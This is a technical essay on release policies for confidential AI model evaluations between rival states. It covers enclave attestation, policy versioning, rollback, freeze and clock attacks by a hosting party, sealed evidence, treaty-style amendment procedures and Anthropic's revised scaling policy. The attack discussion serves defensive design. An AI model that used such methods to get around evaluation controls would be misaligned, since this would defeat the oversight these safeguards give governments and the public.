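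A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation, which creates a risk that State B can avoid when drafting the policy. Suppose State B had agreed to an output schema with no label for a complete weapon plan and had refused an emergency clause. State A could argue that State B had helped to create the situation in which it could warn people only by breaking the treaty. The International Law Commission's commentary requires the contribution to be substantial, so the argument might fail, but Hungary's experience makes it a serious one. Even if the plea succeeds, State B may owe compensation, and its duty of secrecy resumes when the emergency ends.

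### Declaring the laws that bind each side

A release policy that leaves out compulsory disclosure overstates the secrecy a party can provide. With the earlier figures, an owner gains 10 from taking part and loses 100 from an extra disclosure. If the policy describes only an emergency clause with a 5% chance of use, the owner expects to gain 5. If there is a further 7% chance that the evaluator's country will force a disclosure, the owner will instead lose 2 on average. An owner that learned of this second risk only after signing would have good reason to distrust the next policy.

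Each party should therefore attach a declaration to the policy before the run. The declaration should list the laws that require the party to report a finding, including to whom and by when. It should also identify the people the party cannot lawfully silence and the courts, regulators or parliamentary committees that could demand the result. A company like Company A would name the Californian incident rules and its covered employees.

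Governments also have some duties to disclose. A binding decision of the UN Security Council would prevail over the release policy. The International Health Regulations require a state to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an event on its territory may be an international health emergency. A weapon plan on a computer is probably not such an event, but an infection in a laboratory testing whether the plan works could be.

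When one of these laws applies, the policy should require the disclosing party to warn the other side first if the law allows it, disclose only what the law requires, and ask the recipient to keep the information confidential. Such a disclosure should not count as a breach or cost the party its deposit. Otherwise a company might have to choose between a fine from the state and a penalty under the contract.

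The design of the enclave can also limit what the law can force anyone to disclose. No court can make an evaluator hand over a transcript that it never received, though a court could order the parties to preserve sealed evidence. If any three of five trustees can open that evidence, and three of them live in the same country, its courts might be able to order them to open it. The parties should choose trustees so that no single legal system has power over three of them.

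Declarations go out of date when the law changes. If Company A signed one in early December 2026, it would need to add the New York and Illinois duties by 1 January 2027.

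## Versions and expiry dates of a release policy

If State A and State B test each other's models for several years, they will rewrite their release policy more than once, because laws change and people find mistakes in the grading code. Each exact text is a *policy version*. When someone later questions an old test, both governments need to know which version applies. It is safest for the version in force when the enclave started to govern the run, its result and any evidence the run left, even after a newer version has replaced it for later tests. Otherwise a new version could allow the release of secrets that State A submitted under the old terms.

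### Tying a text to a run

A hash gives each version an identity that neither side can dispute. The states then have to link that hash to the software that ran. The simplest way is to include the policy text in the software that the chip measures for attestation. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's chips take this measurement. The chip loads the software into memory one page at a time and hashes each page together with its position and the hash of everything loaded before it, so loading the same pages in a different order produces a different final value. The policy has to be among those pages, because the measurement does not cover settings that the program loads later.

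The other way is to put the policy's hash in a separate field of the attestation report. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Microsoft uses in its cloud. A customer's policy lists every action that the cloud company's software may request from the enclave. At launch, the host writes the policy's hash into this field, which nobody can change afterwards. Software inside the enclave hashes the policy it received and checks that the two hashes match. A key service can then release the customer's decryption keys only to an enclave whose report contains the expected hash.

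Both states could use the same arrangement. State A would hold the key to the model's weights and State B the key to the questions. Each would release its key only to an enclave whose rules matched the hash of the version that state had agreed to. An enclave running altered rules could still start, but it would not receive the two keys it needs to run the test.

A hash shows whether two texts differ, but not whether the difference matters. *TrustMee* (2026) describes a partial solution for cloud software, which is to divide a policy into fixed rules and data about one deployment, and to hash the rules separately. Operators can then change the data without getting a new hash approved, while any change to the rules changes the hash. State A and State B could treat the run number and the model's identity as data. They should treat the label thresholds, the output schema and the recipients as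 rules, because otherwise State B could change an alarm threshold and call it a routine update.

AMD's chips also support a looser check, in which a party accepts any software that a trusted signer has authorised, without knowing its exact hash. This suits a company that often updates its own programs. But when the parties are rival states, whoever holds the signing key could change the rules unnoticed, so each state should compare exact hashes.

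The result should also include the version of the policy that applied. The enclave can write a short record containing the version number, the policy hash, the hashes of the model and the test, the run number and the starting time. An AMD report has 64 bytes for software-chosen data, enough for a 32-byte hash of this record and a 32-byte random number to prove that the report is fresh. The record needs both the version number and the policy hash because two different texts could be called "version 2", and hashes alone do not show which text came first.

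### Bringing back an old version

The signatures on version 1 remain valid after version 2 replaces it, so someone could start an enclave with version 1 again and produce a valid attestation. In computer security this is called a *rollback attack*. Software companies face it when an attacker offers users an old release with a known flaw. State B might want to return to an old version that revealed more about the model, and State A might want to return to one that had no alarm.

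The Update Framework, an open specification for protecting software updates, uses version numbers to prevent rollback. A user's program stores the version number of the last file it trusted and rejects any file with a lower number. For the file that lists the trusted signing keys, the number must rise by exactly one each time, so a program that last trusted version 3 must fetch and check versions 4 and 5 before accepting version 6. This stricter rule also stops an attacker from jumping to a very large number, which would make every later genuine version look out of date.

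This defence works only if the last trusted version number is stored and checked. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records a flaw in one program that implemented the specification. For most files, the program compared the new file's version number with zero instead of the last trusted version number, so it accepted every old version. A newly started enclave has the same problem because it retains nothing from before its last shutdown. The two governments should therefore record the latest version number themselves and refuse to send a model or questions to any enclave with an older version. A test needs material from both governments, so a rollback fails if either one does this.

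A strict counter also prevents a return to the last working version if a new release turns out to be faulty. MITRE, an American research organisation, describes this drawback for the built-in software of devices. If version 2 of their policy fails, State A and State B can avoid the problem by signing a version 3 with the same rules as version 1, so the counter still rises.

### Hiding a new version

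In a *freeze attack*, the attacker keeps presenting the version the victim already has, so the victim never learns of a newer one. State A and State B would both know about version 2, because they would have agreed to it. But the neutral body that receives the results, the trustees who guard the evidence and the technicians who run the machine might not know about it. If State A's technicians kept sending the neutral body results from version 1, a version counter would not help, because version 1 would still be the highest number the neutral body had seen.

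The Update Framework's *Security* page gives the principle that "trust should expire if it is not renewed." Every signed file has an expiry date, after which a user's program must reject it. Files signed with the most important keys can have later expiry dates, because those keys are kept offline and are slow to use. At short intervals, an automated process also signs a small statement identifying the current files. An attacker who blocks newer files can keep a user on old ones only until the latest statement expires.

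Suppose a policy version lasts three months, and each day both governments sign a statement, valid for two days, that the version is still current. Someone who intercepts the messages to the neutral body can then hide a new version for only two days instead of three months. Either government could stop all testing by refusing to sign, but this gives it no new power, since it can already withhold its model or questions. A missing statement should block only new tests. If it also blocked the emergency clause, State A could stop an emergency warning by not signing.

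Signing keys also need replacing, because officials leave and keys get stolen. Under The Update Framework, enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new ones must both sign the file that introduces the new keys. If version 1 of that file requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, version 2 needs at least two from the old list and three from the new. An outsider who trusted only the original keys can follow this chain of signed files to the current ones. State A and State B should count their signatures separately, so that neither can reach the total alone. The chain fails if a thief gets enough of the old keys to sign a replacement, and the parties then have to exchange new keys by some other route, such as in person.

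### What time is it inside the enclave?

An expiry date is useless if the host can change the clock used to check it. *Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) points out that enclaves do not protect the time they get from the operating system, even though some services need it to check permissions. If State A hosted the enclave, it could in July set the clock back to May and run an expired version of the policy.

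Newer chips partly solve this. According to *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025), Intel's and AMD's current designs for protecting whole virtual machines include a counter that a malicious host cannot secretly alter. But the counter only measures elapsed time, so the enclave still has to learn the date from outside.

The host can interfere with that too by delaying messages. In the usual method, the enclave sends a request at time T₁ on its own clock, and a time server receives it at T₂ and replies at T₃ on the server's clock. The reply arrives at T₄ on the enclave's clock. The enclave then corrects its clock by

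θ = (T₂ − T₁ + T₃ − T₄) / 2,

which assumes that both messages took equally long. If the host holds back the reply by ten minutes, T₄ is ten minutes too late and the enclave sets its clock five minutes slow. Bettinger and colleagues counter this by having a group of enclaves check one another's clocks, which works as long as attackers control fewer than half of the machines.

Their system aims for accuracy of about a millisecond, but a policy that expires at midnight requires far less, so the two states could use a simpler method. The enclave sends each state a new random number, which the state signs together with the current date and time. If a reply takes longer than a minute by the chip's counter, or if the two times differ by more than a few minutes, the enclave does not start. Neither state could then turn the clock back alone.

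A policy version may also expire during a run. The Update Framework avoids a similar problem by recording the time once, at the start of an update, and using that time for every later check. A run that begins at 23:50 on the last day of version 1 should likewise finish under version 1.

### Four things that can expire

"This policy expires on 31 May" could mean four different things, and the parties should give each its own date.

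| What ends | Possible term | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to start a run | Three months after the version takes effect | The enclave and both governments, which hold the keys to the model and the questions |
| Validity of the result | 180 days after the run, or sooner if an assumption fails | Anyone who relies on the result |
| Stored evidence | 210 days after the run | The trustees, who destroy their shares of the key |
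| Duty of secrecy | Ten years for the labels, no end for weapon details | The two governments, by promise |

Permission to run, the evidence and secrecy should expire on different dates. If secrecy ended with permission to run, then on 1 June State B could publish every result from March. If the evidence disappeared that day, nobody could investigate a doubt that arose in July. The evidence should outlast the result, with extra time for a dispute, and secrecy should outlast the evidence.

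Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model, the software around it and the way people use it. They recommend that each finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. They also want a fresh review after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident.

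In the State A test, the assumptions behind a "low" label might be that State A has not trained the model further, that nobody has leaked the questions and that the grading code works. State B cannot see whether State A has retrained its model, so the policy should require State A to report any retraining. Even without a report, the result covers only the exact weights identified by its hash. A lapsed result is still a true record that those weights received a "low" in March, but governments should stop treating the label as evidence about the model in use today.

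Automatic lapsing suits reassuring results better than alarming ones. If a "high" label lapsed whenever State A retrained its model, State A could remove the label with an hour of extra training while keeping a copy of the dangerous weights. A "high" label should remain in force until State A passes a new test and accounts for the old copies.

### Evidence that a new version cannot reach

When an enclave shuts down permanently after a run, as in the 2026 pilot that Trask and colleagues describe, a later version of the policy cannot release anything that existed only in the enclave's memory. For example, even if two governments both signed a version 2 that allowed experts to read the transcript of a March test, that transcript would no longer exist.

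If the enclave seals the transcript instead, the choice of key determines which programs can open it later. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* describes two choices on Intel's chips. The chip can derive the key from the measurement of the exact program, so any change to the program produces a different key and a new version cannot open the old data. Or it can derive the key from the identity of whoever signed the program, so other programs from the same signer, including later versions, can open the data.

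This choice is critical for rivals. If State A's transcripts were sealed to a signer, whoever held the signing key could write a program that printed them in full, so State A should insist on sealing to the exact program. Sealing to the signer is an easy mistake to make because the simplified sealing function that Intel (2016) offered programmers used the signer's identity by default.

Tying the key to the exact program is safer but less flexible. If the policy text is part of the measurement, the program for version 2 cannot open anything from version 1. The parties can write a migration step into version 1 that gives the key to a successor program only if both governments have signed that program's hash. Without this step, only the version 1 program can read the evidence, so the parties must keep a working copy of that program. The rule against rollback must then allow version 1 to be started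 again, or the evidence will be locked permanently. The simplest solution is to put the reading function in a separate small program that cannot run new tests.

The machine's owner may also be able to block access. Intel's design includes a value that the owner can change to make everything sealed on the machine unreadable, for example before lending the machine to someone else. Restoring the old value makes the data readable again. If State A hosted the enclave, it could change this value to withhold evidence during a dispute. Giving trustees shares of a separate key would avoid that problem.

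### How long to keep the evidence

Sealed evidence becomes less useful over time, while the risk of theft remains. Suppose that being able to check a doubtful result is worth 50 units, and that the chance of a doubt arising is 4% in the first month and halves every three months. Keeping the evidence is then worth 2 units in the first month, 1 in the fourth and 0.5 in the seventh. If thieves have a 0.1% chance each month of getting the transcript, and the theft would do 500 units of harm, the expected harm from keeping it is 0.5 units a month. The benefit falls to that level in the seventh month, so the parties should destroy the evidence after about seven months, or the 210 days given in the table.

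These numbers are invented, and the harm from theft is the hardest to estimate. A transcript of a harmless run contains little besides State B's questions. A transcript that contains a weapon plan would do far more harm if stolen, but investigators are also most likely to need it. Keeping only the dangerous transcripts for longer would reveal which runs had gone wrong, so the parties should set the same deletion date for every run. They could let the panel extract a short, signed summary of a dangerous transcript before the full text is deleted.

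Destroying the key to an encrypted file has the same effect as deleting every copy of the file, which nobody can prove has been done. If five trustees hold shares of the key and three shares are needed to rebuild it, the key is lost once three trustees destroy their shares.

### Security patches

If researchers find a flaw that lets them into the enclave, the parties need to fix it within days, while a change to what the enclave may reveal deserves weeks of negotiation. Treating every repair as a new policy version would leave the flaw open while the parties negotiate, but repairs still need to be checked because one side could otherwise hide a rule change in an update.

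An AMD report already lists the versions of the chip's built-in software separately from the measurement of the programs running on it. Each state can therefore demand a minimum version and raise it after a flaw without changing the policy hash. Anati and colleagues similarly distinguish a product's version number from its security version number, which rises only when a release fixes a security problem. A minimum version is not always enough. Asad and colleagues report that researchers extracted the secret behind the signing keys of one early generation of AMD chips. Anyone with that secret can forge a report showing any version, so the only safe response is to refuse those chips.

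Repairing the operating system inside the enclave changes the main measurement. If the policy's hash is in its own field, both states can see that the text is unchanged, but they also need to know whether the repaired software still applies it in the same way. A program could keep the rule "release the label only" but change what it counts as a label. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) proposes that reviewers sign certificates identifying the exact component they examined. The two states could agree in advance that an urgent repair takes effect once a reviewer from each side has certified that it does not change the release code. Any change to the grading code should count as a policy change, even if it only corrects a mistake, because it can turn a "low" into a "high".

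A repair also changes the key for anything sealed to the exact program, so the repaired program could not read the March transcripts. The old program could, but it would still have the flaw. Version 1's migration step should therefore cover repairs as well as new policies.

### A doubt in July about a test in March

Suppose version 1 releases two labels and seals the transcript. A panel may ask questions about the transcript from an agreed list and receive a yes or no to each. Version 2 adds an alarm and lets the panel read whole answers.

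| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Version 1 takes effect |
| 10 March | State B tests State A's model, and both labels are "low" |
| 31 May | Permission to start runs under version 1 ends at midnight |
| 1 June | Version 2 takes effect |
| 12 July | State B finds that version 1's grading code overlooks chemical weapons |
| 6 September | The March result would normally lapse |
| 6 October | The trustees destroy their shares of the key to the March transcript |

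State B discovers the mistake by running the grading code on sample answers that its own scientists wrote. It does not know whether State A's model gave any such answer in March. Version 1 still governs the March run, so the panel cannot read the answers as version 2 would allow. But if the agreed list of questions includes "Did any answer describe a workable chemical weapon?", the panel can start version 1's reading program and get a one-bit reply. Version 1's evidence can be questioned until October, even though permission to run new tests under that version ended in May.

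The March labels should lapse on 12 July, eight weeks early, because they depended in part on the grading code working. This leaves the model's status unknown, which is different from "high". Version 1 should allow either state to tell everyone who received the labels that they have lapsed. Otherwise, the neutral body would keep relying on them until September.

If version 1 had sealed nothing, the two states could only test the same weights again under version 2, and State A could refuse. If version 1 had sealed the transcript but its list contained no question about chemical weapons, the evidence would exist but no rule would let anyone ask about it. The states would have to agree on a new question for an old run before the trustees destroy their shares on 6 October.

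## Changing the policy by agreement

State A would have to consent to an amendment adding a question about the March test, and by then State B would already have found a reason to ask it. Consent is much harder to get after a run than before it, and the two governments will face this problem again however carefully they write the policy.

### Why every policy has gaps

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't settle what happens in every situation that could matter. Listing all those situations is often impracticable, so *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) examines how far a built-in procedure for revising the terms can fill the gaps. It finds that such procedures are severely limited, because the parties can always cancel the contract and negotiate a new one. For example, the release policy might require all testing to end if the two states fail to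 agree on an amendment by a deadline. If both would lose from that, they will probably agree to go on testing when the deadline passes. Both know this beforehand, so the deadline puts little pressure on either to compromise.

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that unforeseen events need not matter if the parties can foresee what those events might be worth to them. State A and State B cannot describe the next danger, but they might agree that there is a 1% chance of a finding whose disclosure would benefit State B by 1,000 and harm State A by 20. They could then base the contract on those values and fill in the physical details later.

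In Maskin and Tirole's notation, the contract is a function f that takes a pair of payoff functions, v = (v₁, v₂), and returns a number k and a payment y. The payoff functions give the value of each option to each party. The number k stands for an action that nobody could describe at signing, such as releasing the name of a toxin. After the event, a "deciphering key" matches each number to a real action. Outsiders can't check the values, so the contract also needs a procedure that makes honest claims the best strategy. That procedure may contain the rule "do what State B proposes", but not "release the name of the toxin", because nobody knew at signing that the danger would involve a toxin.

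The result depends on the parties sharing the same estimates of how likely each set of values is, and on the best contract treating two events alike if each side's values are the same in both. Both parties must also learn what happened, although Maskin and Tirole conjecture that their result would hold without this condition. The parties must also be able to commit not to renegotiate, or at least be averse to risk. Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to give the idea of incomplete contracts a rigorous basis.

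A confidential evaluation meets these conditions poorly. Nobody has a reliable probability for an unforeseen kind of danger, and after a run in a sealed enclave, neither government knows what the model wrote. The enclave does help with commitment, because once the key is gone, the governments cannot recover a transcript even if they later agree to.

The theory still suggests defining release rules by consequences rather than by topics such as biology and hacking. A list of topics leaves out whatever the drafters forgot, whereas asking whether any answer describes a workable way to kill many people also covers weapons they never considered. Simple grading code can't reliably answer that question, so a panel should be allowed to ask it about sealed evidence.

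### Bargaining before and after a run

Suppose the two states are considering a rule that would disclose the finding worth 1,000 to State B, and that finding has a 1% chance of occurring. Before the run, State B expects to gain 10 from the rule and State A expects to lose 0.2. If State B pays State A 1, both come out ahead. If the states take turns as owner and evaluator on the same terms, each expects to gain 9.8 overall without any payment.

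Now suppose they leave the rule out, and after the run State B infers the danger from the label and its own questions. State A still loses only 20 by disclosing, but State B would now give up as much as 1,000 to get the disclosure. If they split the gain of 980 evenly, State A receives concessions worth 510, perhaps lifted sanctions, and State B has a net gain of 490. Economists call this *hold-up*, where one party exploits the fact that the other can no longer go elsewhere.

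The prospect of hold-up can also discourage State B from writing good questions before the run. Suppose State B has to spend 8 on questions good enough to reveal the danger. With the rule in place, it expects to gain 9 after paying State A, so the questions are worth writing. If it expects State A to hold it up, its expected gain is only 1% of 490, or 4.9, so it doesn't write them. The danger then goes unnoticed, and neither state gains anything.

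State B can also block a disclosure that State A wants to make. If State A's model does well and State A wants to show the full answers to a nervous ally, it needs State B's consent, because the answers would reveal the questions.

Even without a dramatic finding, the two states learn something from each run about whom the policy favours. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models agreements in which one party is favoured but nobody knows which at the start. Either party can leave at any time, and does so once it is sufficiently convinced that the other is favoured. Such agreements usually end too early or last too long. Vague terms prolong them by slowing down the learning, while precedents can end them sooner. A release policy has to be exact enough for a program to apply, so the states can't rely on vague terms to prolong their agreement. They should settle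 the main terms early, while both still have reason to expect a gain.

### What a request to amend reveals

Asking for an amendment can give away information even if the other side refuses. Suppose State A's own scientists are worried about 10% of the models it submits. Just before a test, State A asks for narrower output for 40% of the worrying models and 5% of the others. In 1,000 tests, State B receives 40 requests about worrying models and 45 about the rest, so a request raises the probability that the model is worrying from 10% to 47%.

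State A may have an innocent reason for requesting a change, such as a newly discovered leak in the output code. But if it knows the request will look suspicious, it may keep quiet and tolerate the leak. The remaining requests then become more suspicious, because fewer of them are innocent. If State A makes requests for only 1% of the harmless models, State B receives nine requests about them, and the probability that a request concerns a worrying model rises to 82%.

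If State B, the evaluator, asks for wider output just after a test, State A also learns that State B has seen something in the label that State A could not see. If the request concerns one step in making a weapon, State A can guess what some of the questions were about. State B could hide this by asking for wider output after every run, but State A would soon refuse such requests routinely.

Fixed review dates make a proposed change less revealing because they give both sides an ordinary reason to ask for one. If State A proposes narrower output at a scheduled review for 60% of its worrying models and 50% of the others, a proposal raises the probability that a model is worrying only from 10% to about 12%. The rules could also require each government to submit a document of the same length on the same day, even if it wants no changes.

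A notice period reduces what either side can gain by choosing when to change the policy. State A and State B replace their policy every three months, so they could hold a review on the first day of each version's last month and let any change take effect with the next version. An owner worried about next week's test could not then change the rules for it. It could still postpone the test, so the parties should fix the test dates separately.

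Because an amendment applies only to future runs, State B gains little by requesting wider output in response to a result. State B can ask to test the same weights again, but State A will know the new terms when it decides whether to agree.

These protections delay corrections. If State B found a mistake on 2 August, the day after a review, the correction would have to wait until 1 December. Either government can stop testing in the meantime by withholding its materials. A danger that can't wait should be handled under the emergency clause, whose consequences and limits the two sides agreed on beforehand.

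### When both sides agree to reopen a result

The rule about future runs protects each state from the other, so they can waive it together. They might do so if both doubt that a label was correct, or if the reassurance from a short answer would outweigh the harm to each of them. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (New START), the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, had a similar arrangement. Each side could publish data about its own weapons, and either could publish the total numbers. Other information from carrying out the treaty, along with site diagrams and geographic coordinates, stayed secret unless both sides agreed in a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, to release it.

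Consent to add a question about an old evaluation should specify the run, the exact question and who will receive the answer. A general agreement to "reopen March" would let the parties argue later about how much they had released. If a company built State A's model and lent it to the government, the company's consent may also be needed. Version 1's migration step must also allow a new reading program that includes the added question.

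A refusal can be revealing, because State A can run its own model in private before it answers. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the March transcript contains a chemical weapon, and that State A would agree to the question in 90% of harmless cases but only 30% of dangerous ones. A refusal then raises the probability from 3% to about 18%. State B may therefore learn something even if State A says no, which gives State A reason to resent the question.

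An enclave could reduce this pressure. At each review, both governments would get the same menu of old runs and questions and privately mark the ones they were willing to reopen. The enclave would reveal only those that both had marked. If State A marked nothing, it would never learn which questions State B wanted to ask. State B would learn that State A had not agreed, but that would mean little if State A often left the menu blank. The method can't handle a question that isn't on the menu.

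Requiring both governments to agree to a change doesn't protect everyone else. After an alarming result, both might prefer to delete the alarm from the policy and say nothing, for instance because each had a similar model. The neutral body that receives the alarms should therefore have to approve any change that would weaken them, and should receive notice of every new version.

### Two treaties with an easier route for technical changes

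The parties also need a way to make small corrections without reopening the whole bargain. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons worldwide, has an ordinary route for amendments and a simplified one for changes to its annexes. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* makes the ordinary route deliberately hard:

1. A state sends its proposal to the Director-General of the organisation that runs the treaty, who circulates it.
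2. At least a third of the member states must support further discussion within 30 days. A special conference then meets, no sooner than 60 days after the proposal went out.
3. A majority of all member states must vote in favour, and a single vote against defeats the proposal.
4. The amendment takes effect for everyone 30 days after all the states that voted for it have ratified it.

The simplified route covers administrative or technical changes to the annexes and any change to the list of chemicals that the treaty controls. The Director-General has 60 days to assess the effects. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, recommends that the members adopt or reject it. If the Council recommends adoption and nobody objects within another 90 days, the change is approved, and it normally takes effect 180 days after the members receive notice.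 The process can therefore take about a year even if everyone agrees. One state's objection can delay a change but can't veto it, because the proposal then goes to the full conference of member states, which can approve it by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus.

The drafters excluded from this easier route the sections of the Confidentiality Annex that set general principles for handling secrets and protect sensitive sites during inspections. They also excluded the rules on challenge inspections, which one state can demand at another's facilities. State A would want the same protection for its output schema.

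The convention has also had to deal with a danger that its lists left out. On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding new chemicals to the most strictly controlled list. According to the Conference of the States Parties' *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the members adopted the change on 27 November 2019, more than 13 months later. They also adopted a separate proposal from Russia. China Daily quotes the organisation's statement that the threat was evolving and that chemical weapons had recently been used. The organisation's head called the update the first to that annex in the treaty's history, which went back to 1997. A year is a reasonable delay for updating a list of chemicals but far too long for AI evaluations, since State A may have replaced the model several times by then.

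New START gave its commission the narrower power to change the treaty's detailed protocol, provided the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". Any other amendment had to go through the same procedure as the original treaty, which in the United States included Senate approval. *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a fact sheet from the US Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, gives examples from an earlier treaty's commission, such as new procedures for confirming the size of a missile's first stage and for giving notice of rescheduled activities. Both sides had to agree even to changes made through the commission, so it only made agreement quicker.

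The commission normally met at least twice a year, and its discussions were confidential unless both sides agreed otherwise. A request at a regular, private meeting attracts less attention than a special summit. In the commission, the two countries also regularly had to agree on how much telemetry (the data a missile transmits during a test flight) to exchange, a decision that resembles setting an output schema. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 2* (2012) set the amount each side would provide. If one side believed that the other was developing a new kind of strategic weapon, it could raise the question in the commission, but the treaty did not specify what had to happen next.

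Both treaties depend on a distinction between technical and substantive changes, and rivals will argue about it. To settle these disputes, State A and State B could run the old and new code on a large set of sample answers that both had approved. If any output differed, the change would count as substantive. Identical outputs would not prove that the two versions were equivalent, so reviewers would still have to read the code.

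### A fast route in a digital system

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, adopted a constitution in 2023 under which holders of its digital tokens vote on changes to its core software. Discussion, voting and waiting periods take about five weeks. The waiting periods give users who dislike a change time to withdraw their money before it takes effect. In a security emergency, nine of the twelve members of an elected Security Council can change the software immediately, but they must publish an explanation afterwards.

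Arbitrum doesn't require unanimous agreement for any change. This is workable because users who disagree can usually leave with their money during the delay. State A can't leave this way after a run, because it can't take back a secret once the enclave has released it. Arbitrum's users also lose the protection of the delay when the council acts in an emergency, so they have to trust nine people not to misuse a very broad power.

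Rivals could act as quickly if they limited what the fast route could do. A small joint committee might be able to stop new runs or withdraw a faulty label within hours, but it could never release anything more. A mistaken suspension causes some delay, and the parties can undo it. Releases beyond the ordinary output would still need the emergency clause or the consent of both governments.

| Procedure | Ordinary change | Faster change | What one party can block |
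|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Special conference and ratification | Approval if nobody objects within 90 days | Changes to the main text and the protected secrecy rules |
| New START | Same procedure as the original treaty | Agreement in the commission | Everything |
| Arbitrum | Token vote and waiting periods, about five weeks | Nine of twelve council members, at once | Nothing |
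| Sunset clause | Renewal on a fixed date | None | Renewal |

### Sunset and renewal

A sunset clause ends an agreement on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. In *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos found that the typical agreement in a random sample of international agreements has a limited term. Just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones had limited terms. Such terms are common even though they may seem to weaken a promise, since many scholars of international relations think that states become credible by tying their own hands.

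Koremenos attributes this to uncertainty about who will gain. In the mathematical model of *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), states learn from experience how an agreement divides the benefits, and the more uncertain they are at the start, the more they want a short agreement followed by renegotiation. In the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, for example, Brazil and Colombia wanted export quotas that preserved their large market share, while African producers expected to grow. Both groups could accept quotas that neither would have accepted permanently, because they knew they would negotiate again.

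Renegotiation has its own drawbacks. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, finds that states use limited terms more when they are uncertain and risk-averse, and less when those terms are burdensome. In the 2001 model, renegotiation is also less worthwhile when there is more noise, meaning variation in outcomes that hides how the agreement itself is working. At the 6.4% alarm rate calculated earlier, 20 runs would produce only one or two alarms, too few to show whether the policy favours State A or State B. The states could use the quarterly reviews to correct documented mistakes and renegotiate the overall balance once a year.

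Expiry also changes what happens if the parties disagree. A permanent policy keeps the old rules in force, which helps whoever prefers them. Under a sunset clause, testing stops, so the state that needs the tests less could demand concessions from the other at every renewal. An automatic one-month extension would give them time to finish negotiating, but unlimited extensions would make the policy permanent again.

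A sunset clause gives the parties an occasion to agree, but it can't make them do so. New START had a term of ten years and allowed an extension of at most five. It took effect on 5 February 2011, according to the US Department of Defense. The United States and Russia used the full extension, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

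Also in February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on the 24th. The policy, first published in 2023, had set out which safeguards Anthropic's models would need as they became more capable. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

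Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if competitors with similarly capable models have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

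Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave a further reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic could have been forced to stop if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so he felt enormous pressure inside the company to conclude that none had. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He argued that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", rather than hard to change any policy.

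Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post objected that some people had made career decisions because of the promise, and that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of people relying on it in this way. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and earlier versions let it relax its safeguards in some circumstances if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund acknowledge this, but say that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. On balance, they prefer an honest revision to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

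The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also thought that Anthropic had broken promises and made future cooperation harder, but gave it credit for saying so in advance instead of quietly changing the rules just before a release. Karnofsky, too, thought that a change at the last moment would have sent a much worse signal. This agreement between supporters and critics is some evidence for scheduled reviews. But when Anthropic revised the policy, it could already see that the old rule was likely to become a heavy burden on the company, because its leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years.

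The procedure also gives outsiders little protection. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting a trust that oversees the company's mission. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. It lists three more versions issued by 26 May 2026, all within about three months of version 3.0.

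The comparison with State A and State B is limited because Anthropic made a promise about its own conduct and could change it without anyone's consent, while each state needs the other's consent to amend the release policy. No secret was at stake in Anthropic's case. The evidence about lost trust also consists of a few people's reactions and doesn't measure whether others became less willing to cooperate.

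Karnofsky's point about pressure applies more directly to the two states. If an alarm automatically led to sanctions, State A would fight for a less sensitive alarm at every review, and both governments might prefer grading code that missed things. A milder first consequence, such as a private meeting, would make it easier to keep the alarm accurate. The dispute over what Anthropic had promised suggests that the two states should also tell the neutral body plainly which parts of the policy they can change and how much notice they will give.

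### The chemical weapon that the schema left out

On 12 July, State B found that version 1's grading code overlooks chemical weapons. Suppose that version 2 uses the same code and that no list of questions mentions chemistry. State B can explain its request by showing State A the sample answers that exposed the flaw. This explanation reveals little about what State B has inferred from State A's labels.

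The joint committee can suspend new runs the same day. It can't add a chemical label without approval from both governments, because that would change what the enclave reveals. Adding this third domain would increase the number of possible label sets from nine to 27, and the most information the labels could convey from about 3.2 bits to 4.8.

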